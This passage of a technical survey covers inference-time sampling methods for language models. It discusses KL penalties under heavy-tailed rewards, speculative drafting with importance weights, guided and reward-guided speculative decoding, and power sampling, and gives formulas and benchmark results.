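If extreme rewards are common enough, a KL penalty can fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, some distributions have an arbitrarily high average reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference model. These distributions produce answers with enormous rewards slightly more often than the reference model does, which need not improve true quality. The tilted distribution does not exist for such a reward, because the average of exp(reward/λ) is infinite for every λ. Real models write texts of limited length,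 so the average stays finite, but a few extreme answers can dominate it, and a sampled estimate will usually miss them. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. The smaller one appeared light-tailed on random tokens, and the other appeared light-tailed on text from a language model but gave ambiguous results on random tokens. They also prove that if errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper bound, relaxing the penalty can raise quality without limit. They doubt that errors are independent in practice, and suggest a bounded reward as one way to prevent the failure that heavy tails can cause.

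## From June 2025: small draft models as proposals

Sampling more completions makes an estimate of the energy term less noisy, but a large model generates each one slowly. A small model from the same family generates similar text much faster. From mid-2025, several methods used a small model to generate the candidates and the large reference model mainly to compute the probability it assigns to them. Importance weights then correct for the difference between the two models. How much time this saves depends on how much noise the weights add.

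### Why scoring a text is faster than writing it

To generate one token, a processor has to load all of the model's parameters from memory. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues, 2026) explains that this loading takes most of the time and leaves most of the processor's arithmetic capacity unused. For an existing text, a single run of the model computes the probability of every token, so the processor loads the parameters only once.

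Adding tokens to a run takes almost no extra time until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, at 295 tokens in one of their worked examples. Beyond that, time grows in proportion to the number of tokens. If a sampler needs 16 candidates of 50 tokens each, the reference model can generate them in parallel in 50 runs, one for each token position. Scoring all 800 tokens takes one run, which lasts about as long as 2.7 of those generation runs.

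Speculative decoding uses this difference to speed up ordinary generation. A small draft model writes a few tokens, and the reference model scores them in one run. The sampler accepts each token with probability min(1, p_ref/p_small). At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution and discards the rest of the draft. The output follows the reference model's distribution exactly, but the speed depends on how often the sampler accepts draft tokens. The same rule doesn't work for the tilted distribution, because the acceptance probability would contain the unknown normalizer Z. Self-normalized weights avoid this because Z cancels.

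Emara and colleagues weight samples even without a reward. Several particles each draft a block of tokens, the reference model scores the blocks, and the sampler resamples the particles with weights p_ref/p_small when the effective sample size gets too low. Every round adds the same number of tokens, so the speed is predictable but the accuracy varies, the reverse of speculative decoding. With a 1-billion-parameter draft model and a 70-billion-parameter reference model, the method was 5.2 times as fast as ordinary generation and 2.36 times as fast as an optimized speculative decoder. Accuracy stayed within 3 percent of the reference model's. They note that the weights could also include a reward, but did not test a reward model.

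### The corrected weight

Let $p_{\mathrm{small}}$ be the small model's distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term of the energy term by it gives

$$E(x) = \sum_y p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda} = \sum_y p_{\mathrm{small}}(y \mid x)\; \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{small}}(y \mid x)}\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

The right-hand side is an average over the small model's completions, in which each completion has the weight

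$$w(y) = e^{r(y)/\lambda}\, \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{small}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The same weight can also be used to select among finished answers. Soft best-of-N with w in place of exp(reward/λ) approaches the reference model's tilted distribution, even though the small model generated every answer.

The correction keeps the average right but changes the variance. The table shows this for opening B with different small models, again assuming only one correct and one wrong completion.

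| Small model's chance of a correct completion | Weight if correct | Weight if wrong | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 20 | 0.57 | 6.4 | 79.3 |
| 0.60 (same as reference) | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 19.4 |
| 0.80 | 7.5 | 2 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.94 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 |

A small model that is right half as often as the reference model needs about 4.1 times as many completions for the same precision. Drafting therefore saves time only if a draft takes less than about a quarter as long as a completion from the reference model. A model with 1.5 billion parameters takes roughly 21 percent as long per token as one with 7 billion, if loading time is proportional to size. Scoring adds about 5 percent in the example with 16 candidates, so drafting with this pair of models would take about as long as using the reference model alone. Each additional draft also needs a reward score, which can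 take longer than writing the draft.

The last two rows show that a proposal model that already favors high-reward completions gives less noisy estimates than a copy of the reference model, and that the variance vanishes when the proposal is the tilted distribution itself. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) therefore proposes adapting the small model to human preferences before it drafts, which takes far less computation than adapting the large one. Standard speculative decoding would reject many of the adapted model's tokens because it compares them with the unchanged reference model. The method replaces the acceptance rule with one designed to produce the text an adapted reference model would write.

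### How mismatch grows with length

The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so small disagreements between the two models multiply. A useful measure of the mismatch is the second moment of the ratio p_ref/p_small, which is the average of its square over the small model's drafts. It equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the reference model from the small one, so it is 1 when the models are identical. Without a reward, N drafts have an effective sample size of about N divided by this second moment.

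Emara and colleagues show that if tokens are independent, the second moment for a block is the second moment for one token raised to the power of the block's length. If the second moment for each token is 1.01, the second moment for the block is about 2.7 after 100 tokens and 145 after 500. A thousand drafts are then worth about 370 samples from the reference model at 100 tokens, and about seven at 500. Real tokens depend on those before them, and Emara and colleagues expect this formula to overstate the loss.

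Correcting one short step at a time avoids most of the loss. Suppose a sampler draws 16 candidates for each 50-token step, keeps one, and repeats this ten times. It generates as many tokens as drawing 16 whole answers of 500 tokens. The second moment for a single step is 1.64, so the soft best-of-N bound limits the KL divergence to 0.04 nats per step, or 0.4 nats over all ten steps. With 16 whole answers, the bound is 2.3 nats, and lowering it to 0.4 would take about 300 answers.

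However, choosing between steps requires a way to judge an unfinished answer. The exact criterion is the energy term, but estimating it from drafted completions reintroduces the problem of long texts with uneven weights. The small-model variant of Li and colleagues' ETS still estimates the term this way. Guided Speculative Inference, an earlier method, avoids the problem by scoring each step with a process reward model.

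### Guided Speculative Inference

Geuter and colleagues combine the correction with soft best-of-N and a fallback to the reference model. For each reasoning step, the algorithm does the following:

1. The small model drafts M candidates for the next step.
2. The process reward model scores each candidate, and the reference model computes its probability. Together these give a tilted reward,

$$\tilde r(y) = r(y) + \lambda \log \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{p_{\mathrm{small}}(y)}.$$

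3. The sampler picks one candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\tilde r/\lambda}$, which is the corrected weight.
4. If the chosen candidate's tilted reward is above a threshold, it becomes part of the answer. Otherwise the reference model writes M new candidates, and the sampler picks one of them by soft best-of-N.

The rewards lie between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.5, and λ is 0.05, so a step with a perfect reward falls below the threshold only if the small model is more than e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely to write it as the reference model.

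In one of the paper's examples, this check caught a rounding error. The small model rounded 233/43, which is about 5.419, to 5.5. The process reward model gave the step 0.998, but its tilted reward was 0.148 because the reference model was about 24 million times less likely than the small model to write it. The sampler rejected the step, the reference model rounded to 5.4186, and the final answer was correct. The check can also reject correct steps if the reference model would word them very differently.

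With λ = 0.05, the sampler chooses steps more greedily than the tilted distribution over finished answers requires. Suppose the process reward model scores each opening by its chance of success, giving A 0.1 and B 0.6. At this λ, B's energy term is six times A's, so the exact step rule chooses B with probability 0.60. Exponentiating the scores instead makes B's weight e¹⁰ times A's, and the sampler chooses B almost every time. The theory covers this only by treating each step as a complete answer.

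For a single step, Geuter and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the tilted distribution is at most ε if

$$M \ge \frac{(1 + \chi^2)\, e^{2/\lambda} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}.$$

The proof follows the one for soft best-of-N, with the corrected weight in place of exp(reward/λ). For λ = 1 and χ² = 2, about 201 candidates guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 nats. For the λ that Geuter and colleagues use, the factor $e^{2/\lambda}$ is e⁴⁰, and the guarantee would take more than 10¹⁸ candidates. The bound is this loose because it allows for a worst-case reward, where weights reach $e^{1/\lambda}$ but average only 1. Geuter and colleagues advise against using the bound to choose settings.

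The mismatch between the models was moderate in practice. On 50 MATH500 problems, χ² per step averaged 1.48 for Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and 3.91 for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion. It reached 109 and 155, respectively, at single steps. These estimates come from 64 drafts per step by the small model, so they can miss steps that the small model rarely writes but the reference model favors.

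The bound applies to the algorithm without the fallback. With the fallback, the output does not approach the tilted distribution, even with unlimited candidates. For example, if 10 percent of the steps in the tilted distribution fall below the threshold, rejecting them and drawing once more from the same distribution gives steps above the threshold 1.1 times their intended probability and steps below it a tenth of theirs. For the complete algorithm, Geuter and colleagues instead prove that any shortfall in average true reward relative to the tilted distribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/√M. The proof assumes, among other things, that steps above the threshold are better than average.

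### What drafting saved

The table gives percent accuracy averaged over five mathematics and science benchmarks. All three methods choose among M candidates at every step. Times are in seconds per problem, calculated as the average time per step multiplied by the average number of steps.

| Models | M | Small model alone | Guided Speculative Inference | Reference model alone | Time, guided | Time, reference |
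|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 1 | 50.4 | 54.4 | 58.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 4 | 55.5 | 59.5 | 61.3 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 16 | 57.8 | 60.0 | 62.1 | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 64 | 58.1 | 60.7 | 62.4 | 21.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3 | 1 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 67.5 | 8.4 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 56.6 | 65.2 | 68.9 | 15.0 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 | 16 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 69.4 | 33.3 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3 | 64 | 59.7 | 67.0 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 119.7 |

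The fallback accounts for much of the accuracy when there are few candidates. With only one candidate, there is nothing to choose between, so without the fallback the method would be the small model alone. The fallback added 4 points for Qwen2.5-Math and 10 for Qwen3. With more candidates, the version without the fallback caught up and was the only method still clearly improving at 256 candidates. For Qwen2.5-Math, the sampler accepted 77 percent of the chosen drafts with four candidates and 82 percent with 16. For Qwen3, it accepted 88 percent with four and 92 percent with 16.

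With 16 candidates, the Qwen3 pair produced 51 percent more steps per second than the reference model alone. But it also needed more steps per problem, so the time per problem fell by only 26 percent. The largest reduction Geuter and colleagues report is 28 percent, with four candidates. For Qwen2.5-Math, the time saving disappeared at 64 candidates, and at 256 the guided method took about 15 percent longer than the reference model.

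The process reward model is a likely reason, because it has 7 billion parameters, several times as many as either small model, and scores every candidate regardless of which model generated it. Geuter and colleagues found that it took up a significant part of the running time, and they expect larger savings from a smaller reward model. With 256 candidates from the Qwen2.5-Math models, using the small model in place of the reference model throughout shortened a step only from 5.88 to 5.46 seconds.

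These comparisons hold the number of candidates fixed, but a user could also save time by drawing fewer. With Qwen3, the reference model reached 67.5 percent accuracy in 13.7 seconds with a single candidate per step. Guided Speculative Inference took 33.3 seconds to reach 66.9 percent with 16 candidates, and reached only 67.2 percent with 256. With Qwen2.5-Math, the reference model scored 61.3 percent with four candidates, and no setting of the guided method exceeded that. Drafting was competitive only with very few candidates, where it was faster but less accurate.

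### Accepting drafts on reward alone

*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that omits the likelihood ratio. The small model drafts one step, and a process reward model scores it. If the score is at least 0.7, the sampler keeps the step. Otherwise, the large model writes the step instead. The large model doesn't score drafts, so it doesn't have to run at all on easy problems. With 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, the smaller model handled 48 percent of MATH500 problems alone.

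With 7- and 72-billion-parameter models, the method solved 88.0 percent of MATH500, compared with 85.6 percent for the large model, and used about 4.4 times less arithmetic. Over six benchmarks, it averaged 72.7 percent, compared with 71.8 for the large model. Majority voting over 64 answers from the 7-billion-parameter model also reached 88.0 percent on MATH500, but averaged 69.8 over the six benchmarks.

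If the reward is accurate, omitting the correction doesn't necessarily reduce the success rate. If a small model completes opening B correctly with probability 0.3, and the reference model rewrites every wrong draft, the overall chance of success is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, higher than the reference model's own 0.6. The risk comes from errors in the reward. In the 233/43 example, reward-guided speculative decoding accepted the wrong rounding and reached a wrong answer.

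Results were also weaker on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions. Liao and colleagues had no process reward model for it, so they scored unfinished answers with an outcome reward model, and they did not tune the threshold carefully. Their method's answers won 18.9 percent of comparisons with a GPT-4 model's answers, while the large model alone won 24.5 percent and the small one 7.1 percent.

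The theorem for reward-guided speculative decoding guarantees only that the average reward of a step is at least the small model's, provided that the large model's average reward is also at least that high. Geuter and colleagues object that this guarantee can hold without any improvement over the small model and does not cover the distribution of the output. In their tests, with 16 Qwen3 candidates per step, reward-guided speculative decoding averaged 60.9 percent, six points below their method.

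However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the correction. Liao and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.7 for a single draft, and a step picked from 16 drafts passes it far more easily. The sampler accepted 98 percent of these steps, so it rarely used the large model. Even with one candidate per step, the comparison is uneven. Guided Speculative Inference led by 4.1 points, but it had the reference model rewrite 19 percent of the steps, compared with 5 percent for the other method. Some of its lead must come from using the better model more often.

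### Several draft models

Importance weights fail if the small model never generates something that the reference model might. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (Rowan and Khisti, 2026) therefore proposes drafting with several small models, so that only one of them needs to be able to generate any given step. For example, a model trained on code may draft steps that a model trained on mathematics would miss.

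A simple rule divides p_ref by the probability under the model that wrote the draft. The balance heuristic, an older technique for combining samplers, instead divides by the average probability under all D draft models:

$$w(y) = e^{r(y)/\lambda}\, \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} p_j(y)}.$$

With the balance heuristic, a draft that is very unlikely under one model no longer gets an enormous weight if it is likely under another. Suppose one small model completes opening B correctly with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.9, and each writes half the drafts. Under the simple rule, the variances of their weights are 79.3 and 0.6, or about 40 on average. Their average chance of a correct completion is 0.6, the same as the reference model's, so the balance heuristic gives correct completions a weight of 10 and incorrect ones a weight of 1, and the average variance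 falls to about 12. Using only the second model would lower the variance further, but that requires knowing in advance which model suits the problem.

Rowan and Khisti prove that when each model contributes the same number of drafts, the balance heuristic minimizes their upper bound on the KL divergence among all valid weightings. They stress that this does not minimize the divergence itself. The bound also contains the factor $e^{2/\lambda}$, which makes it too loose to be useful in their experiments either, since they use the same λ of 0.05.

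The experiments drew drafts from three 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, trained for mathematics, general instructions and code, and used the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model as the reference. The baseline drew the same total number of drafts from the small mathematics model alone. The table gives the percentage of problems solved out of 100 from each dataset.

| Drafts per step | MMLU-Pro, one model | MMLU-Pro, simple rule | MMLU-Pro, balance heuristic | MATH-500, one model | MATH-500, simple rule | MATH-500, balance heuristic |
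|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 39 | 42 | 88 | 84 | 82 |
| 12 | 44 | 49 | 45 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| 48 | 44 | 43 | 52 | 89 | 82 | 89 |
| 192 | 52 | 51 | 44 | 87 | 83 | 87 |

With 100 problems, a score near 45 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so most of these differences could be chance. Averaged over all seven draft counts that Rowan and Khisti tried, the balance heuristic solved 45.3 percent of the MMLU-Pro problems and the single model solved 45.1 percent. On MATH-500, the single model solved 87.4 percent and the balance heuristic 85.9 percent. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, the balance heuristic did produce drafts with higher tilted rewards, especially when there were few drafts. Every draft model has to score every draft, which added about 3 to 10 percent to the time per step in the two largest settings.

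### Adjusting the proposal during the search

All these methods choose their draft models before the search begins. A sampler can also use the rewards of earlier answers to improve its proposal during the search. Adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) does this without a second language model. It adds random noise to the reference model's pre-logits, the vector from which the last layer computes the score of each possible next token.

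The model then always takes the highest-scoring token, so the noise determines the whole answer. The noise vector $v_t$ at position t comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean $u_t$ and variance σ² in every direction. All the means start at zero. Each round has three parts:

1. Draw 32 sequences of noise vectors, generate the 32 answers, and compute their rewards.
2. Weight each sequence by exp(reward/λ), multiplied by its density under noise with zero mean and divided by its density under the current proposal. Up to a constant, the weight is

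$$w = \exp\left(\frac{r}{\lambda} - \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t u_t \cdot v_t\right).$$

3. Replace each mean $u_t$ by the weighted average of the vectors $v_t$.

If a coordinate has the values −1, 0.5 and 2 in three draws with normalized weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, its new mean is 1.4. The next round therefore searches near the noise that led to good answers. The likelihood ratio is easy to compute because both distributions are Gaussian. With a single round and λ close to zero, the method reduces to best-of-N on the noisy answers.

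The target here is a tilted distribution over noise rather than over the reference model's own answers. Kanai and colleagues also weaken the correction in practice by multiplying the sum in the exponent by a factor between 0 and 1. After 32 rounds, they return the highest-reward answer from any round. The method is therefore a search for high reward, and it is as vulnerable to a flawed reward as best-of-N.

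They compared the adaptive method with best-of-1,024, which generates the same number of answers, on two datasets of human preferences with three language models and two reward models. The adaptive method reached a higher average reward in all 12 combinations. With Llama-3-8B on one dataset, it averaged −1.39, compared with −2.38 for best-of-1,024. Its reward was lower than best-of-N's in the early rounds and higher later, as the proposal improved.

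The difference was smaller when GPT-4 judged the answers. On the Stanford human preferences dataset, it chose the adaptive method's answers more often than best-of-N's in all six combinations, by 1 to 14 points. On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the adaptive method was ahead in three combinations, level in two and slightly behind in one. Each comparison used 100 randomly chosen prompts.

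The adaptive method's rounds have to run one after another, whereas best-of-N can generate all its answers at once. Processing several prompts together keeps the hardware busy. With four prompts at a time and eight answers per round, the adaptive method took 9.35 seconds per prompt, against 6.83 for best-of-32. Grouping prompts of similar length reduced the adaptive method's time to 7.38 seconds.

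## October 2025 to May 2026: the model's own likelihood as the reward

Reward functions take time to run and can be wrong. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) proposed replacing them with the probability that the language model gives its own answers. Their method, power sampling, draws answers with probability proportional to $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^\alpha$ for some α above 1, which makes likely answers even more likely. The idea came from a debate about reinforcement learning, in which several studies had suggested that it mostly concentrates a model's output on answers that were already fairly likely before training. If so, sampling from a sharper version of the original model's distribution should bring much of the benefit without training.

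### Likelihood as a reward

The power distribution is a tilted distribution. Take the log-likelihood as the reward, $r(y) = \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, and set λ = 1/(α − 1). Then

$$p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda} = p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha-1} = p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}.$$

The usual choice of α = 4 corresponds to λ = 1/3. The energy term of a partial text $x$ splits into the likelihood of the text so far and an average over its future:

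$$E(x) = p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{\alpha-1}\, \zeta(x), \qquad \zeta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha-1}\right].$$

Substituting this into the step rule gives

$$p^*(x' \mid x) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x' \mid x)^{\alpha}\, \zeta(x').$$

The model gives $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x' \mid x)$ directly, so the sampler only has to estimate the future factor ζ. This factor always lies between 0 and 1, but the likelihoods inside its average vary by many orders of magnitude. With α = 4, two answers whose log-probabilities differ by 10 get weights that differ by a factor of e³⁰, or about 10¹³. Soft best-of-N with these weights would therefore nearly always return the most likely answer in the batch.

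### Why a lower temperature is not enough

Many samplers already sharpen the distribution one token at a time by lowering the temperature. A temperature of 1/α raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales the results to sum to one, which is the step rule without ζ. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference ζ makes with a model that answers "what is 2+2" by either planning or guessing. The model plans with probability 0.4 and guesses with probability 0.6. Its answer is right 95 percent of the time after planning and 55 percent of the time after guessing.

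| Answer | Reference model | Temperature 1/4 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, correct | 0.38 | 0.165 | 0.548 |
| Plan, wrong | 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Guess, correct | 0.33 | 0.577 | 0.312 |
| Guess, wrong | 0.27 | 0.258 | 0.140 |
| Total correct | 0.71 | 0.742 | 0.860 |

At the lower temperature, the model guesses 84 percent of the time because guessing is the more likely first step. The power distribution favors planning because it almost always leads to a single answer, with overall probability 0.38, while guessing splits its probability between two answers, with 0.33 and 0.27. The future factor is about 0.81 after planning and 0.13 after guessing, which outweighs guessing's advantage at the first step.

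In this example, the most likely answer happens to be correct. If the 0.38 answer were wrong, power sampling would favor it just as strongly.

### The Markov chain sampler

Karan and Du sample from the power distribution by rewriting from random positions, as QAlign does, but they build the answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block, the sampler makes ten attempts to improve the text so far. Each attempt rewrites from a random position to the end of the current block, using the reference model at temperature 1/α.

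Because of this temperature, most of the Metropolis–Hastings acceptance ratio cancels, leaving a comparison of how concentrated the model's predictions are along the new and old endings. This concentration is measured by the product of $\sum_v p(v)^\alpha$ over the rewritten positions, where *v* runs over the vocabulary. In the planning example, if every proposal rewrites the whole answer, the chain always accepts a change from guessing to planning and accepts the reverse 16 percent of the time. If the chain starts from a low-temperature answer, the probability of planning is 36 percent after two steps and 54 percent after ten, close to the target of 55 percent.

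Each attempt rewrites half the text on average, so the total number of tokens generated grows with the square of the answer's length. Karan and Du estimate that their sampler generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary generation for a typical 679-token answer. The waiting time increases by a larger factor because each attempt must finish before the next begins. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) measured a wait 10 to 43 times as long as for ordinary generation. They also calculate that ten attempts per block would take at least six times as long even if the sampler rewrote only the latest block.

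Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, blame the uniform choice of positions. The power distribution differs from the reference model mainly at a few clustered positions where the next token is uncertain, so most rewrites start where there is little to change. Their sampler skips predictable blocks and concentrates its rewrites near uncertain tokens. But choosing positions selectively does not guarantee better answers. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the Markov chain only at positions flagged by a trained classifier. On 120 problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, accuracy was 9.8 percent, compared with 10.0 percent for ordinary sampling. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 samples fell from 30.0 to 24.2 percent.

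### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for reasoning, which they used to train the same models on problems from the MATH dataset. They tested both methods on MATH500, the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, and GPQA Diamond, the 198 highest-quality science questions in GPQA. The table gives percent accuracy with one answer per problem.

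| Model | Benchmark | Reference model | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
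| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On the Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO in mathematics and did better on code, which the GRPO models had not been trained on. Its large lead over GRPO on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini is weak evidence for power sampling, because GRPO had made that model worse than it was before training. Lowering the temperature alone, which takes no extra time, also produces much of the improvement. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained.

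Power sampling has a clearer advantage when a user draws several answers. As the number of answers per problem grew, the share of MATH500 problems with at least one correct answer leveled off early for GRPO but kept rising for power sampling, which matched the reference model's share at the largest numbers. Reinforcement learning had reduced the variety of the answers more than power sampling did.

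### Estimating the future factor from completions

Ji and colleagues replaced the Markov chain with a direct estimate of ζ. For each candidate $x'$, the reference model writes M completions $y_1, \dots, y_M$, and the estimate is

$$\hat\zeta(x') = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_m \mid x')^{\alpha-1}.$$

Their practical version works in blocks of 192 tokens. It samples candidate next blocks, keeps the eight most likely, and generates eight completions for each. To save time, it stops each completion after another 192 tokens. It then picks a block with probability proportional to $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x' \mid x)^{\alpha}\, \hat\zeta(x')$.

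Each $\hat\zeta$ is unbiased, but the sampler divides it by a sum of such estimates to obtain probabilities, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. Ji and colleagues reduce this bias from order 1/M to order 1/M² by applying the ordinary jackknife to the estimated probabilities. The correction can produce negative probabilities, though none occurred in their experiments. Without it, accuracy was 4.3 points lower on average across three models and three benchmarks.

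The jackknife does not remove the bias from cutting the completions short. The block version also sharpens the distribution more than its nominal α of 4 implies. It samples its candidates from the reference model, so likely blocks already appear more often, and the exact weight for such samples has an exponent of α − 1 rather than α. Keeping only the most likely blocks sharpens the distribution further.

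The method solved 75.8 percent of MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 74.8 percent for the Markov chain, and took 0.22 minutes per problem instead of 2.5. With Qwen2.5-32B, it solved 74.8 percent, compared with 73.8 percent, and took 0.36 minutes instead of 4.1. Ji and colleagues report that it typically takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary generation. Longer lookahead completions did not reliably improve accuracy. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, completions of 48 tokens gave 74.8 percent accuracy in 0.09 minutes, and completions of 768 tokens gave the same accuracy in 0.38 minutes.

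### Power-SMC: weights without completions

Azizi and colleagues use no completions at all. Power-SMC grows 64 particles in parallel, drawing each next token from a proposal *q*, and multiplies the particle's weight by

$$w_t = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x)^{\alpha}}{q(v \mid x)},$$

where *v* is the token drawn. The average of this weight is $\sum_v p_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x)^\alpha$ whatever the proposal. Azizi and colleagues prove that among proposals that look only at the text so far, temperature 1/α gives the least variance. The weight then equals its average for every token, so it no longer depends on which token the sampler draws.

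It still depends on the text before that token. A particle keeps most of its weight where the model's next-token predictions are concentrated and loses weight where they are spread out. In the planning example, both first steps get the same weight. After the second step, planning has 6.1 times the weight of guessing, which corrects the low-temperature probabilities. This correction comes one step late, and in a real answer it may come hundreds of tokens late, after resampling has removed the better particles.

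To reduce this risk, Power-SMC raises the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. At each increase, it multiplies each particle's weight by the likelihood of its text so far, raised to the amount of the increase. The final target stays the same, so the gradual increase needs no bias correction beyond using enough particles. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raised accuracy from 74.0 to 76.2 percent and the effective sample size after 64 tokens from 14.5 to 27.5. Without resampling, accuracy was 72.6 percent.

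Azizi and colleagues tested four models on MATH500, GSM8K, GPQA and HumanEval. Power-SMC had the best accuracy of the training-free methods in 13 of the 16 combinations, and it took 0.8 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary generation. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, it reached 71.5 percent and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary generation, while the Markov chain reached 70.6 percent and took 28 times as long. Power-SMC's speed depends on spare processor capacity, since 64 particles still require about 64 times the arithmetic. A server busy with other users' prompts has less spare capacity.

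Azizi and colleagues' largest lead over GRPO, 22 points on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-7B, is probably inflated because they took the GRPO score, 56.1 percent, from Karan and Du's tests. The untrained model scored 32.9 percent in those tests and 64.0 percent in Azizi and colleagues' own.

### Forecasts at resampling time

*The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) brought the future factor back into the particle method. Its sampler weights each block by $p_{\mathrm{ref}}^\alpha/q$, as Power-SMC weights each token. When it resamples, it multiplies each particle's weight by $\psi^{0.5}$, where ψ estimates the future factor. The estimate affects how many copies a particle gets but not how the particle generates text. The sampler uses a separate cumulative score to choose which finished answer to return.

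They tried two ways of computing ψ. One averages the scores of two short completions per particle. The other uses a small network that takes the model's last hidden state as input. They trained the network on 14,468 examples to reproduce the choices that completions would have led to. They don't use a jackknife. They show theoretically that even an imperfect ψ reduces the number of particles needed if it tends to be higher where the weights understate a particle's prospects.

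Averaged across three 7-billion-parameter models and three benchmarks, each version was about 2.4 points more accurate than the same sampler without ψ, but the gains were uneven. On GPQA, completions raised accuracy from 32.3 to 42.9 percent with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but lowered it from 33.3 to 32.3 percent with DeepSeek-Math-7B. DeepSeek's GPQA answers had a median length of 27 characters, which leaves little for resampling to improve. Nguyen and colleagues report running time only relative to the Markov chain. All their versions took a small fraction of its time, and the one without ψ was usually the fastest.

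The next table collects the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The best-of-32 method returns the answer with the highest likelihood.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 by likelihood | 68.4 | 51.2 | 34.3 |
| Majority voting, 16 answers | 78.9 | 59.1 | 38.4 |
| Markov chain | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Scalable Power Sampling | 75.8 | 60.4 | 40.9 |
| Power-SMC | 76.1 | 64.0 | 33.3 |
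| Particles without ψ | 74.4 | 62.2 | 32.3 |
| Particles, ψ from completions | 78.2 | 61.6 | 42.9 |
| Particles, ψ from a network | 76.4 | 64.0 | 38.9 |

Power-SMC's GPQA score comes from a stricter reading of the answers, under which the Markov chain scored 33.8. The standard error is about 4 points on HumanEval and 3.5 on GPQA, and Nguyen and colleagues ran each setting once, so many of these differences could be due to chance. On MATH500, majority voting did better than every form of power sampling, and Ji and colleagues found it slightly ahead of GRPO too. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, majority voting scored 67.0 percent against 70.8 for Scalable Power Sampling.

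### Confidence in masked diffusion models

Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied a similar idea to diffusion. A masked diffusion model has no simple formula for the likelihood of a finished text, but at every step it gives a probability for each token it fills in. Their sampler runs several particles and multiplies each one's weight by the probabilities of the tokens it has just kept:

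$$w_t = \prod_{j \in S_t} p_{\mathrm{ref}}(v_j \mid x_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of positions filled at this step and $v_j$ is the token at position *j*. The sampler resamples by these weights and finally returns the particle with the highest one.

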